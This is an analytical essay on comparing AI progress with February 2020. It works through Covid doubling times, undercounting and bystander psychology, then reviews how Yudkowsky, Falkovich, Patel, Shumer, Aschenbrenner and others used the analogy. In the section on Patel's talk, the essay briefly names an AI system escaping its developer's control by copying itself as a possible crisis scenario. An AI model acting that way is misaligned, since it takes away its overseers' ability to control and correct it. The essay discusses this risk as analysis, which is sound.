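# Comparing AI Progress with February 2020: The Pandemic Analogy and Its Limits

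## What happened in early 2020, and what the comparison claims

In February 2020 the virus that causes Covid-19 was already spreading through Europe and the United States, while most people, markets and governments there carried on as usual. A month later much of daily life had stopped. Some writers on AI risk, AI company leaders and investors think that artificial intelligence is now at the same stage, growing fast but still small enough to dismiss. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay by a startup founder for the general public, opens with "Think back to February 2020." This February 2020 comparison relies on real events and simple arithmetic about doubling, but also on several claims about AI that facts about a virus cannot establish.

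### January to March 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, picked up the first sign of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, in a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia". WHO (2020) later published a dated log of the events that followed. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. On 14 January WHO was still relaying a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", but a week later its regional office called the evidence for such transmission very clear. An emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly over whether to recommend declaring a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's highest alarm. On 30 January the committee agreed to recommend it, and WHO declared the emergency. Outside China there were then 98 known cases in 18 countries, and no deaths.

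People in London or New York had to judge the risk from those small numbers. On 4 February, with 176 cases outside China, WHO's Director-General told member states that they had "a window of opportunity" and should use it to prepare. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, kept rising and closed at a record 3,386 on 19 February, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *29 Days Later* (2020). Five days later, the leaders of a joint WHO-China mission warned that much of the world was not ready, "in mindset and materially", for the measures China had used.

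Then the closures came almost all at once. Worldwide confirmed cases passed 100,000 by 7 March, Italy locked down on 9 March, and WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. *COVID-19's Effects on the Economy and the Fed's Response* (Ihrig, Weinbach and Wolla, 2020) gives a US timeline in which most of the familiar shutdowns fall within five days. The NBA suspended its games on 11 March. Two days later, states announced school closures and the president declared a national emergency. By 15 March, the federal government was advising people to avoid gatherings of more than ten.

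Britain's mandatory lockdown began on 23 March. The S&P 500 reached its low the same day, 34% below its February peak (Michigan Public, *The Big Comeback*, 2020). US stocks fell further in the financial crisis of 2007–09, losing 57% according to Martin's *Economic Realities and Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), but that fall took about seventeen months and this one took 33 days. The index closed at a new record on 18 August (CNN, 2020), so investors had only a short time to profit from the crash.

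WHO had counted a million confirmed cases by 4 April 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the world's response called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021).

### Doubling, and what a week is worth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so the time it takes to double stays fixed. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* (Muniz-Rodriguez, Chowell and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formula T = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r, where T is the doubling time in days and r is the growth rate per day. An outbreak that starts with N₀ infections has N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days.

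For Covid-19 in Europe, T was about three days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, fitted curves to confirmed cases in many European countries before restrictions took hold and got doubling times between 2.2 and 4.3 days. Most of the early literature, which relied on data from China, had put the figure at five to seven. The difference sounds modest. Starting from 1,000 infections, it comes to this:

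| Day | Infections, doubling every 3 days | Infections, doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 12 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 18 | 64,000 | 8,000 |
| 24 | 256,000 | 16,000 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 32,000 |

Until 20 March 2020, Britain's scientific advisers were working with an epidemic doubling time of five to six days. That day, Pellis and colleagues and a second group each showed them an estimate of about three days.

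In the faster column, there are about 203,000 infections by day 23, and the other 820,000 or so occur in the last week. A government that acts on day 23 therefore faces about a fifth as many infections as one that acts on day 30, because infections that double every three days grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or 5.04, in a week. Most statements that a week's delay was harmful rely on this calculation.

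Acting when there are a fifth as many infections does not necessarily cut the final total to a fifth, and models of England's first wave give different estimates of how much acting a week earlier would have saved. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* models a scenario in which both voluntary distancing and the lockdown start a week earlier, and confirmed cases by 1 June fall by 74%, or nearly fourfold. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* moves only the lockdown a week earlier, and first-wave deaths fall from 48,600 to 25,600, a drop of just under half. Locking down a week later raises them to 132,800. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives a figure of about 23,000 fewer deaths, which matches the second model.

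Part of the gap presumably arises because the models shift different measures in time. By the week before the lockdown, the government had already advised people to keep their distance and growth had probably begun to slow, so an earlier lockdown had fewer doublings left to prevent. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a paper on Spain, gives the simplest form of the rule, which is that delaying the entire response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

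### Where exponential growth ends

No outbreak doubles forever. Its growth is usually pictured as an S-curve (also called a logistic curve or sigmoid), which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a limit. In the simplest form, the growth rate is r × (1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate, N is the current number of cases and K is the limit. When N is 1% of K, the growth rate is still 99% of r, and no real case count is precise enough to show the difference. When N reaches half of K, the growth rate has halved, and after that each day adds fewer new cases than the day before. Early data can therefore give a decent estimate of r but almost no information about K.

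During the pandemic, the business scholar Amar Bhidé argued in *Conflating Convenience with Correctness* that anyone can fit an exponential to the first recorded infections, just as people could fit one to website visits early in the internet bubble of 1999. The fit does not show that the equation is right or that its parameters will stay constant.

Epidemiologists track an outbreak with the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The outbreak grows when this number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. Its starting value, R₀, applies to a population with no immunity and no controls, and most official estimates for Covid-19 were between 2 and 3. Stopping the spread requires preventing a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R₀, which is half if R₀ is 2 and three quarters if it is 4.

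The reproduction number doesn't measure how fast an outbreak grows, though, so estimating how long there is to act requires the doubling time. Pellis and colleagues point to an early study that paired an R₀ of 2.2 with a doubling time of 7.4 days. They show that the same R₀ also fits a doubling time of three and a half days if infected people pass the virus on sooner.

Growth slowed in 2020 mostly because people changed what they did. In China, Muniz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that doubling times lengthened as the authorities restricted travel and contact after the quarantine of Wuhan on 23 January. In Europe and America, the first wave flattened long before immunity alone would have stopped it. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that by 4 July about 15% of people had caught the virus in New Jersey, the worst-hit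 US state in the model, and under 1% in the least affected state. Someone who predicted in February that exponential growth would soon level off would have been right, but only because other people took that growth seriously.

### Why case counts trailed infections

The delay between infection and a confirmed case was partly biological and partly administrative. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms. Where health services tested mainly people who were ill enough for hospital, as Britain did from 13 March, about five more days passed before admission, and laboratory testing took further time. Pellis and colleagues put the total at nine days or more everywhere they looked except Singapore. Infections were doubling about every three days, so new infections on any given day were about eight times the number of new cases, even if every patient eventually got a test. The same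 delay hid the effect of any measure. After Britain's first national step, daily cases kept rising at the old rate for nine days and grew about eightfold.

Most patients did not get a test. Until 27 February, US rules limited testing to close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently travelled to China, so an infection caught from a neighbour could not show up in the figures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explained in *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* that the systems for tracking respiratory illness also picked up nothing unusual at first because it was flu season.

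Davis and colleagues estimated that by 8 March surveillance had detected about 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, estimated infections from deaths. By 12 March the country had 1,514 reported cases from local transmission and 39 deaths, and their simulations gave a median of about 109,000 infections. The 95% range, from about 1,000 to 14 million, is too wide to treat the median as a measurement, but more than four fifths of the simulations had over 10,000 infections. In the same model, the share of symptomatic infections that surveillance detected fell during February, to a low of about 1.5% on the 24th. Testing had not kept up with the growth in infections, so the official count was least informative in late February, when it looked most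 reassuring.

Undercounting distorts the total number of infections more than it distorts the growth rate. If surveillance catches a steady 2% of infections, the reported number is fifty times too low but doubles as fast as the true number. The reported growth rate becomes misleading when that share changes. Confirmed US cases rose from 1,215 on 11 March to more than 10,440 on 18 March, doubling every two and a quarter days, and some of that increase was probably due to laboratories catching up. Still, the growth rate was a much better guide in early March than the total.

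### The comparison as an argument

Applying this to AI requires distinguishing capability from diffusion. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and governments. A model that can draft a sound contract has that capability on the day of its release, but law firms may take years to change how they work.

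With those terms, the February 2020 comparison comes down to five steps:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. Its effects on most people's lives still look small.
3. People, markets and governments judge by present effects.
4. A response that changes the outcome takes time to prepare.
5. The effects will therefore arrive faster than the response, so the time to act is now.

The argument depends on step 4 more than it seems to. The response lag, L, is the time between the first usable warning and an action that changes the outcome. During that lag, a quantity with doubling time T multiplies by 2^(L/T). If a legislature needs two years to pass a law about something that doubles every six months, the thing it regulates will be sixteen times larger than when the debate began. If L is short compared with T, waiting does little harm and most of the reason for alarm disappears, even if growth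 is exponential. In Britain, 53 days passed between WHO's declaration of an emergency and the lockdown, with a doubling time of three days.

There is also a gap between step 1, which is about capability, and step 5, which is about effects. With a virus, the two are closely linked because a fairly stable share of infected people fall ill within a couple of weeks. With AI, the effects also depend on how quickly people and businesses adopt it. Shumer concedes that the ability will need time to "ripple through the economy". The argument must therefore also assume that adoption will be quick enough for growth in capability to produce growth in effects before anyone has responded.

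"Whether AI progress has a growth rate that can be extrapolated" tests step 1. "How quickly capability changes work and daily life" covers step 2 and the missing premise about diffusion. "Whether warnings come in time and institutions act on them" covers steps 3 and 4, and "The investment argument" covers a special case of step 3, the claim that market prices do not yet reflect what is coming. "What earlier correct alarms prove, and when to act early" examines the move from "faster than the response" to "act now". "The case that AI is not like a pandemic" collects the objections to using a virus as the model at all.

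People often confuse this argument with another that also mentions AI and pandemics. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement groups AI with other dangers by how bad the worst outcome could be, and gives no growth rate or date. It includes pandemics as a standing risk that governments should prepare for even in quiet years.

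The February 2020 comparison is a claim about timing, and a person can accept it without believing that AI could cause human extinction, or believe in that danger without accepting the comparison. An economist might expect AI to upend office work within three years and think talk of extinction absurd. A signatory of the 2023 statement might think the danger is real but thirty years off, so that the moment resembling February 2020 is also decades away. The two claims also depend on different evidence. A steep curve of test scores helps in estimating when powerful systems will arrive, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could kill everyone.

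## The warning to the public

The writers who turned the comparison into a public warning mostly think the problem is that many people notice the signs but don't act because they see nobody around them acting. Step 3 of the argument, that people judge by present effects, makes the problem sound more like ignorance.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the social psychologists Latane and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of AI, retold the experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his account, students responded to the smoke 75% of the time if they were alone, and 10% of the time if two actors sat in the same room and pretended not to care. The psychologists also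 ran eight groups of three students with no actors. In five of the eight, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

If each student in the groups of three had acted independently, with a 75% chance of responding, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck would almost never produce a gap that large.

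The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky over something that may be harmless, so each person acts calm while checking how the others react. Because the others are doing the same, everyone takes the calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky had read several replications and expected the finding to hold up, but he added a "maybe" because so many well-known psychology results had failed to replicate.

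He then argued that a fire alarm is useful because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire, and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. But on his account, people hesitate when they see smoke because they fear embarrassment, even if they tell themselves that they are unsure there is a fire. A commenter on the essay offered another explanation for why people respond to alarms, which is that schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. If that is right, people could also rehearse a response to some agreed sign in AI.

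### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AI

Yudkowsky was writing for AI researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, was too far off for safety work to be useful yet. He thought they were in effect planning to wait for some unspecified event to show everyone that it was time to start. He argued that no such event would come, because people could dispute any sign short of AGI itself. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top players at the board game Go, impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods looked fairly general. He still admitted that nobody, including him, knew whether such a win comes ten years before AGI.

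Yudkowsky also did not trust experts to raise the alarm. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and by 1942 he had overseen the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky concedes that other people said "fifty years" and were right. He claims that being right and being wrong feel the same to the person making the estimate, who in either case can't see how to do the thing.

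At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new result on the schemas reached about 70%.

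Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and they gave 121 years. The change in the questionnaire moved the forecast by 77 years. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that the respondents had no real model of the future. A commenter pointed out that the second group had first given dates for a series of particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.

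He asked only that anyone who thought there was no useful work to do on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, spend two hours by the clock trying to think of some. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, noting that if astronomers spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, nobody would wait until year twenty-nine to think about it.

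This argument goes from steps 3 and 4 to step 5 without using step 1. Yudkowsky thought that people could rarely time a major invention with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and his ideal forecaster says "could be tomorrow, could be decades" throughout. His essay is therefore an awkward precursor to the February 2020 comparison, which relies mainly on a steady doubling time. The two are consistent only if capability on particular tests follows a trend while the distance to AGI stays unknown.

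One of his predictions has held up so far. He expected disagreement about how close AGI is to last until the final months, with sceptics listing things that AI still couldn't do, such as writing computer science papers. AI systems have since written such papers, and people still disagree.

### Permission to prepare for a virus

Covid-19 gave Yudkowsky's readers a chance to try the idea in an emergency. Jacob Falkovich, a blogger from the online "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, published *Seeing the Smoke* in the last week of February 2020, when the stock market had just started to fall. In it, Falkovich (2020) said the worst thing that could happen to his readers was to be seen preparing for the virus "before you're given permission to", so he gave them permission. He deliberately made no further case for preparing, since anyone who had followed the news could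 already judge that, and people waiting for others to move could now point to him.

Falkovich's own preparations were small. On 17 February, two days before the S&P 500's record close, he sold 10% of his shares. He also stocked a month of necessities and held off booking flights for a trip in April. A month's dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100, but most people he had spoken to refused to buy them. A cheap precaution is easy to defend even when the danger is uncertain, so Falkovich did not have to be as precise about the probability of disaster as someone proposing to close the schools.

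Falkovich also argued that people misjudge exponential growth. He borrowed a puzzle that psychologists use to catch people who answer on instinct. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when does it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, and the patch covers only a sixteenth of the lake on day 44 and less than 1% on day 41. Falkovich thought journalists made the same mistake when they compared a few weeks of coronavirus deaths with a whole year of flu deaths. His post therefore uses all five steps, with a virus in place of AI. It explains step 3 by saying both that people find doubling hard to picture and that they would rather be wrong along with everyone else than look strange.

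Some commenters thought he had the risk backwards. One wanted "less and not more permission" to panic, arguing that the reaction to Covid was likely to do more damage than the disease. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, saw the pandemic as practice for other disasters and was already comparing it with AI around the end of February 2020. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were then giving a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people, and Martin could imagine facing similar odds of a dangerously fast AI takeoff a few months ahead.

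Another member of the forum, DirectedEvolution, later went through the *New York Times* coverage to see how early Falkovich's warning was. The newspaper ran 85 articles on the virus in the first week of February. DirectedEvolution thought two of them mattered in hindsight, including one on 2 February reporting that the outbreak looked increasingly like a pandemic. Between 23 and 27 February it ran 108 articles, and in many of these the writers accepted that a pandemic was coming. Falkovich's warning came at about the same time as the newspaper's, and DirectedEvolution concluded that the post's main value was as a message to his own community.

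This weakens the heroic version of the story, in which a few outsiders saw what the press had missed. But it supports the smoke-filled room comparison, because a national newspaper had printed the important facts by 2 February and most of its readers changed nothing. WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January was close to an official alarm, yet share prices kept rising for almost three weeks, so an alarm apparently has to come from someone people are used to obeying.

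### Planning for March

In June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave a talk at Manifest, a forecasting conference. *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* (Patel, 2024) starts from the moment when every chief executive and world leader understood that Covid was the main thing happening in the world. Patel argued that a similar moment will come if AI keeps improving, and that it is worth asking beforehand which early mistakes would leave everyone in a bad position when it does.

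Patel's main example from 2020 is testing. In his telling, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention insisted on making its own test and then contaminated it, while the Food and Drug Administration stopped private laboratories from making theirs. By the time tests were plentiful, the virus had spread too far to trace, and the country had lost an alternative to lockdown. He suggested two equivalents for AI. One is the theft of a leading model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because the United States might feel too rushed to take precautions if China stole them. The other is an AI system that escapes its developer's control by copying itself.

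Patel considered Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that backed several vaccines at once, the great success. He credited it partly to economists, Michael Kremer among them, who had worked out in 2004 how a government could take the commercial risk off vaccine makers in an emergency, so the plan was ready when officials needed it. He also suspected that a government in a crisis can do only one thing well. He therefore tried out the deliberately provocative idea that a pause in AI development would resemble China's zero-Covid policy, which in his view only delayed the virus and did great harm. In this analogy, research on aligning very capable AI would be the vaccine and would deserve nearly all the effort.

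One audience member objected that governments do contain Ebola and would have contained Covid if it had killed half the people it infected. Another objection was that someone can want emergency powers ready without wanting to pause anything now. Patel answered that no country gains by letting Ebola loose, whereas the first to build AGI might gain a great deal, and that people disagree about the danger of AI far more than they could about a fatality rate.

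An audience member divided early 2020 into three stages. In January the virus might arrive, and people in power had time to write plans. In February anyone paying attention knew it was coming, but this was not yet common knowledge, and those who knew were looking at each other to see whether it was "okay to say it yet". In March the NBA stopped its games, and Americans believed the threat was real. The speaker thought AI was still in the January stage, when there was time for contingency plans and talks with other countries, "but not time to ask something of the average American".

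Not everyone there believed that recognition comes in a single moment. A doctor who had worked in a New York emergency room at the peak of the first wave described people who surely knew someone who had died and still ignored the rules. Participants raised other doubts too. It is obvious what to count with Covid, but AI is exponential only if someone picks the right thing to plot. AI may not demand something of every citizen from the first day, as Covid did. Nobody expects life to go back to normal after AGI, as people do after a pandemic. Patel himself said there might be no emergency, just a slow loss of influence like that of British landowners during the Industrial Revolution.

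When asked whether March was now inevitable for AI, he said it depended on whether AI would soon speed up its own development so much that progress exploded within about a year. He did not find the case for that very convincing, and expected something "more drawn out". He therefore doubted that the comparison held for speed, though he had worked through it at the greatest length. His argument relies on steps 3 and 4 and leaves step 1 open. He was also asking a small group, the officials and experts who could draft AI's version of Warp Speed, to do so before anyone needs it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the comparison partly with investors in mind, and "The investment argument" covers his version.

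### Trusting the growth rate

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put measurement back at the centre. His blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* recalled how politicians and journalists went on treating the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made it obvious. He thought commentators on AI were repeating the error. They notice that a model which writes programs still makes mistakes, and they conclude that AI will never do such work well, although a few years earlier the same programs would have looked like science fiction. Schrittwieser relies on steps 1 to 3 and wants commentators to look at the trend before they announce a plateau. (He also gave dated forecasts, which belong with the evidence on extrapolation.)

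His complaint is fair against people who treat today's errors as permanent, but less so against those who think the errors come from a limit in the method. Their claim is about K, the ceiling of the S-curve, and steep growth so far can't refute it.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same comparison from the perspective of people who were right about the pandemic. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a Substack essay, retells his version. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most useful ways to do good. While the virus was still mostly in Wuhan, many effective altruists predicted that it would spread worldwide and infect millions. News reports at the time reassured readers that only about 300 people outside China had caught it. The effective altruists relied on public information, but they paid attention to how fast the number of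 cases was growing and ignored how small it was.

WHO's own figures can be used to check this method. Cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to 176 on 4 February, a doubling time of about six days. Someone who extended that rate for sixty days, to 4 April, would have predicted roughly 200,000 cases. By then WHO had counted a million worldwide, most of them outside China. The forecast would have been several times too low, but still far more useful than noting that there were only 176 cases.

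For AI, the essay applies the method to the length of task that models can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months. The essay points out that something that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. This is correct, but something that doubles every seven months grows only about 145,000 times in a decade, a seventh as much. Both numbers are enormous, and the difference between them shows how much a small rounding can change a long extrapolation. The writer concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid, but still thinks it fairly likely that AI capabilities are about to grow extremely fast. The writer's weaker claim is that nobody should be confident of a plateau.

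That fallback is the most defensible form of step 1 in any of these warnings. The essay then moves quickly from capability to an economy that might double within a year, so it also needs the missing premise about diffusion. It asks readers to take the possibility of such growth seriously and to stop treating AI's present limits as evidence against it.

### Shumer's essay

Unlike these writers, the startup founder Matt Shumer reached many people outside his own circle. He posted his essay on X on 10 February 2026, and by that Thursday morning X's counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (Hart, 2026). Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts the reported total at more than 80 million. *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (TBPN Digest, 2026) recounts that he began writing it for his parents over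 Super Bowl weekend because he could find nothing both accurate and easy to read.

Shumer writes that his readers are in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. Most of his evidence comes from his own working life. He describes an app he wants to the AI, leaves the computer for four hours, and comes back to tens of thousands of lines of working code that the AI has already tested by clicking through the app. He says he is no longer needed for the technical part of his job. The managing partner of a large law firm told him that using AI was like having a team of associates on call, and that it became significantly better at his work every couple of months. Shumer concludes that law, finance, medicine, accounting and other screen-based work will soon change the way programming has. He cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate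 half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Fortune printed a shortened version. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening*, also cites numbers from the research group METR, which finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. It also reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.3 Codex helped create itself. Those two items are the nearest the essay comes to an epidemic curve, and they support step 1 better than the anecdotes do. Programming is a favourable case for AI, because a program either runs or fails and the AI can try again at once, whereas a contract may take years to go wrong.

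Shumer's timing is more consistent than his critics might expect. He opens by describing how the world changed in about three weeks. With Covid infections doubling every three days, that is seven doublings. Seven doublings of AI task length, at four to seven months each, would take 28 to 49 months, which is nearly the same period as the "two to five years" he predicts will be disorienting. A doubling of task length need not have as much effect as a doubling of infections. But a reader who concludes from the opening that everything will change by next month has misread the timescale.

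He also explains well why people misjudge the present. Most of them use free AI tools, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones. If he is right about that and about the faster doubling time, a year is three doublings, so free users are judging AI by tools at an eighth of its current level. New infections in Europe exceeded new confirmed cases by about the same factor in early 2020.

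All five steps appear in the essay, but step 4 has a different meaning. In the Covid case, the slow response that mattered was a government's, while Shumer focuses on how individuals respond. He advises readers to pay $20 a month for the best model, spend an hour a day trying it on real work, build up savings and be careful with new debt. He also advises them to lean towards work that depends on trust, physical presence or a legal signature, and to reconsider telling their children that good grades lead to a safe profession. He writes that being early is the biggest advantage available, and that it will disappear once everyone else catches up.

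That advice is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis. Shumer says that AI is a general substitute for cognitive work and is improving at whatever a displaced worker might retrain for. If so, skill with AI tools is useful only while the tools need a human operator. He partly admits this, since the measures he recommends are meant to give people more time. Like Falkovich's beans, the savings make sense whether Shumer is right or wrong.

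Shumer's essay had said that nothing done on a computer was safe in the medium term, but he softened the message within days. According to Hart's headline, he had not been trying to scare people, and he said on CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, he said that AI could already do much of a junior lawyer's work but would not argue cases in court for years, so partners might thrive while new lawyers struggled. Chilson and Frazier (2026) called the essay's tone irresponsible in their reply to it, *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*.

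His best defence was about probability. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him as saying that even at a 20% chance, "people deserve to know and have time to prepare". This claim is much weaker than the essay's "I know this is real", and much better. In late February 2020, Metaculus forecasters gave almost exactly the same chance that the coronavirus would reach billions of people, which it later did.

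Shumer stood to gain from the attention. He told readers up front that he builds and invests in AI, and his investments include the chip company Etched and firms that connect AI models to each other. The essay also invites people to follow him for advice on which model to use. These interests don't make the METR figures wrong, but they are a reason to give the figures more weight than his account of a Monday at work.

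That spring Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also recalled how OpenAI's staff behaved in early 2020. His recollection is relevant to step 3, which concerns how people read a situation before it is obvious to everyone. It can't support step 1, because how a company's staff behaved during a pandemic doesn't show how fast AI improves.

### Jobs, danger and an hour of practice

People who repeat the comparison tend to mix three messages: jobs will change, the technology is dangerous, and everyone should learn the tools now. Shumer's essay is mostly about jobs and learning the tools, while Yudkowsky's is entirely about the danger. The Substack essay that retells MacAskill moves from economic growth to new deadly technologies in a few lines.

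The message about jobs depends most on how quickly organizations adopt AI. It could prove badly wrong even if every capability trend continued, because law firms and hospitals were slow to change. A warning about danger does not depend on widespread adoption, since a single stolen or uncontrolled model might be enough. But it needs evidence that such a model would do serious harm, and measuring how fast capabilities double does not provide that evidence.

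Of the messages to the public, the advice to learn the tools fits the comparison with February 2020 worst. An hour of daily practice with AI has no counterpart in preparing for an epidemic. The advice treats AI as an opportunity that rewards people who start early, which is closer to the internet in 1995. It is probably sensible for many office workers, but a reader who has just heard about Covid will expect a danger, and Shumer then had to explain that he hadn't meant to frighten anyone.

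The smoke-filled room also applies differently to each message. A student can leave the room, and an office worker can open a paid account, without waiting for anyone else. Nobody can escape a dangerous AI system by acting alone, as someone in Patel's audience saw when the discussion turned to what an ordinary citizen could do. Governments and the companies building the systems have to act first on that message, and they watch each other too.

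## The investment argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until April 2024, based an investment strategy on the comparison. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AI would overtake human experts within a few years, and he started a hedge fund with the same name. His version is a good test of step 3, the claim that people judge by present effects, because market prices reflect what investors expect.

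### A group that saw it coming

The Covid passage is in a late chapter of the essay, where Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of advanced AI. He recalls his despair in the last weeks of February 2020 and the first days of March, when he thought the hospitals would soon collapse and almost nobody took the virus seriously. "All I could do was buy masks and short the market," he writes. (Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price.) Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner uses this story to support his forecast that officials will ignore AI for too long and then respond crudely and on a vast scale.

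Aschenbrenner made the case to investors in a podcast interview that month, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Patel asked him why market prices didn't already reflect AGI. If the growth curves implied far more spending on computers than analysts expected, shouldn't those analysts be broke by now? Aschenbrenner answered that he used to believe in efficient markets, but now thought some groups of smart people, such as those in San Francisco, could see the future better than everyone else. He said a similar group had been right about Covid, shorted the market and done very well. He thought an investor might make a hundred times their money if prices came to reflect AGI.

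Patel's question is a short form of the efficient-market objection. Suppose a share is worth $200 on public information and sells for $100. Anyone who notices can buy it, which pushes the price up until the bargain is gone. To profit, investors must therefore know something others don't or judge the same facts better. The growth curves Aschenbrenner relies on are public, so he is claiming better judgement. He says few people take the idea of AGI seriously, and that asking why investors haven't priced it in is like asking why the government hasn't nationalised the AI companies yet.

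That could be true. Markets correct mistakes only when enough people with enough money bet against them, and bets on strange ideas are hard to finance. But his evidence that this happens is the Covid trade, and he gives no names, dates or returns for the group that made the trade.

### When share prices reacted in 2020

Some investors reacted to the virus well before the crash. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) compared the share returns of US companies, adjusting each for how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Such a comparison would show airline shares falling relative to grocery shares even while the index was rising. They divided the period into "Incubation" (2 to 17 January), "Outbreak" (20 January to 21 February) and "Fever" (from 24 February, the first trading day after Italy locked down part of Lombardy).

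Shares in companies that mentioned business with China in their annual filings did badly from the start. In a summary of an early version of their paper, Ramelli and Wagner reported that between 2 January and 6 March these shares returned 7.1% less than those of comparable companies, or 5.3% less within the same industry. About half of the effect of China exposure up to 21 February had appeared by mid-January. On 22 January, United Airlines became the first US company to discuss the virus on a call with analysts.

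The January result is somewhat uncertain. In mid-January WHO had not yet confirmed that the virus spread between people, so investors had very little information, and other news about trade with China may have moved the same shares. Ramelli and Wagner call it only "conceivable" that sophisticated investors were already worried about supply chains. The result for late January and February is more secure, because by then about 30% of companies were discussing the virus on their calls.

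Still, those investors were pricing in a disruption to Chinese trade. The index reached its record on 19 February, so they evidently did not expect the same in America. After 24 February the pattern changed, and Ramelli and Wagner found that companies with large debts or little cash suffered most. Consumer services lost the most of any industry, while food retailers did comparatively well. Investors had reacted quickly to the virus's effects in China but were slow to anticipate the effects of its continued spread. This supports a modest version of Aschenbrenner's premise, that the market as a whole missed the pandemic, but not the stronger claim that "nobody took it seriously".

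Good records of early trades are scarce. Falkovich documented a small sale in mid-February, but he sold to reduce his risk rather than to bet on a fall. Aschenbrenner dates his short to sometime between late February and mid-March, when prices were already falling. He saw the danger before the mayor of New York, whom he mocks for recommending Broadway shows, but he may not have acted before other traders.

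Even a perfectly timed short needed a second good decision, because the index had regained its losses by August. Its low came on the day the Federal Reserve announced new support for large companies' debt, so a trader had to forecast the rescue as well as the epidemic. (Whether success at this shows any skill at judging AI is a question for "What earlier correct alarms prove, and when to act early".)

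### Why boom or doom should raise interest rates

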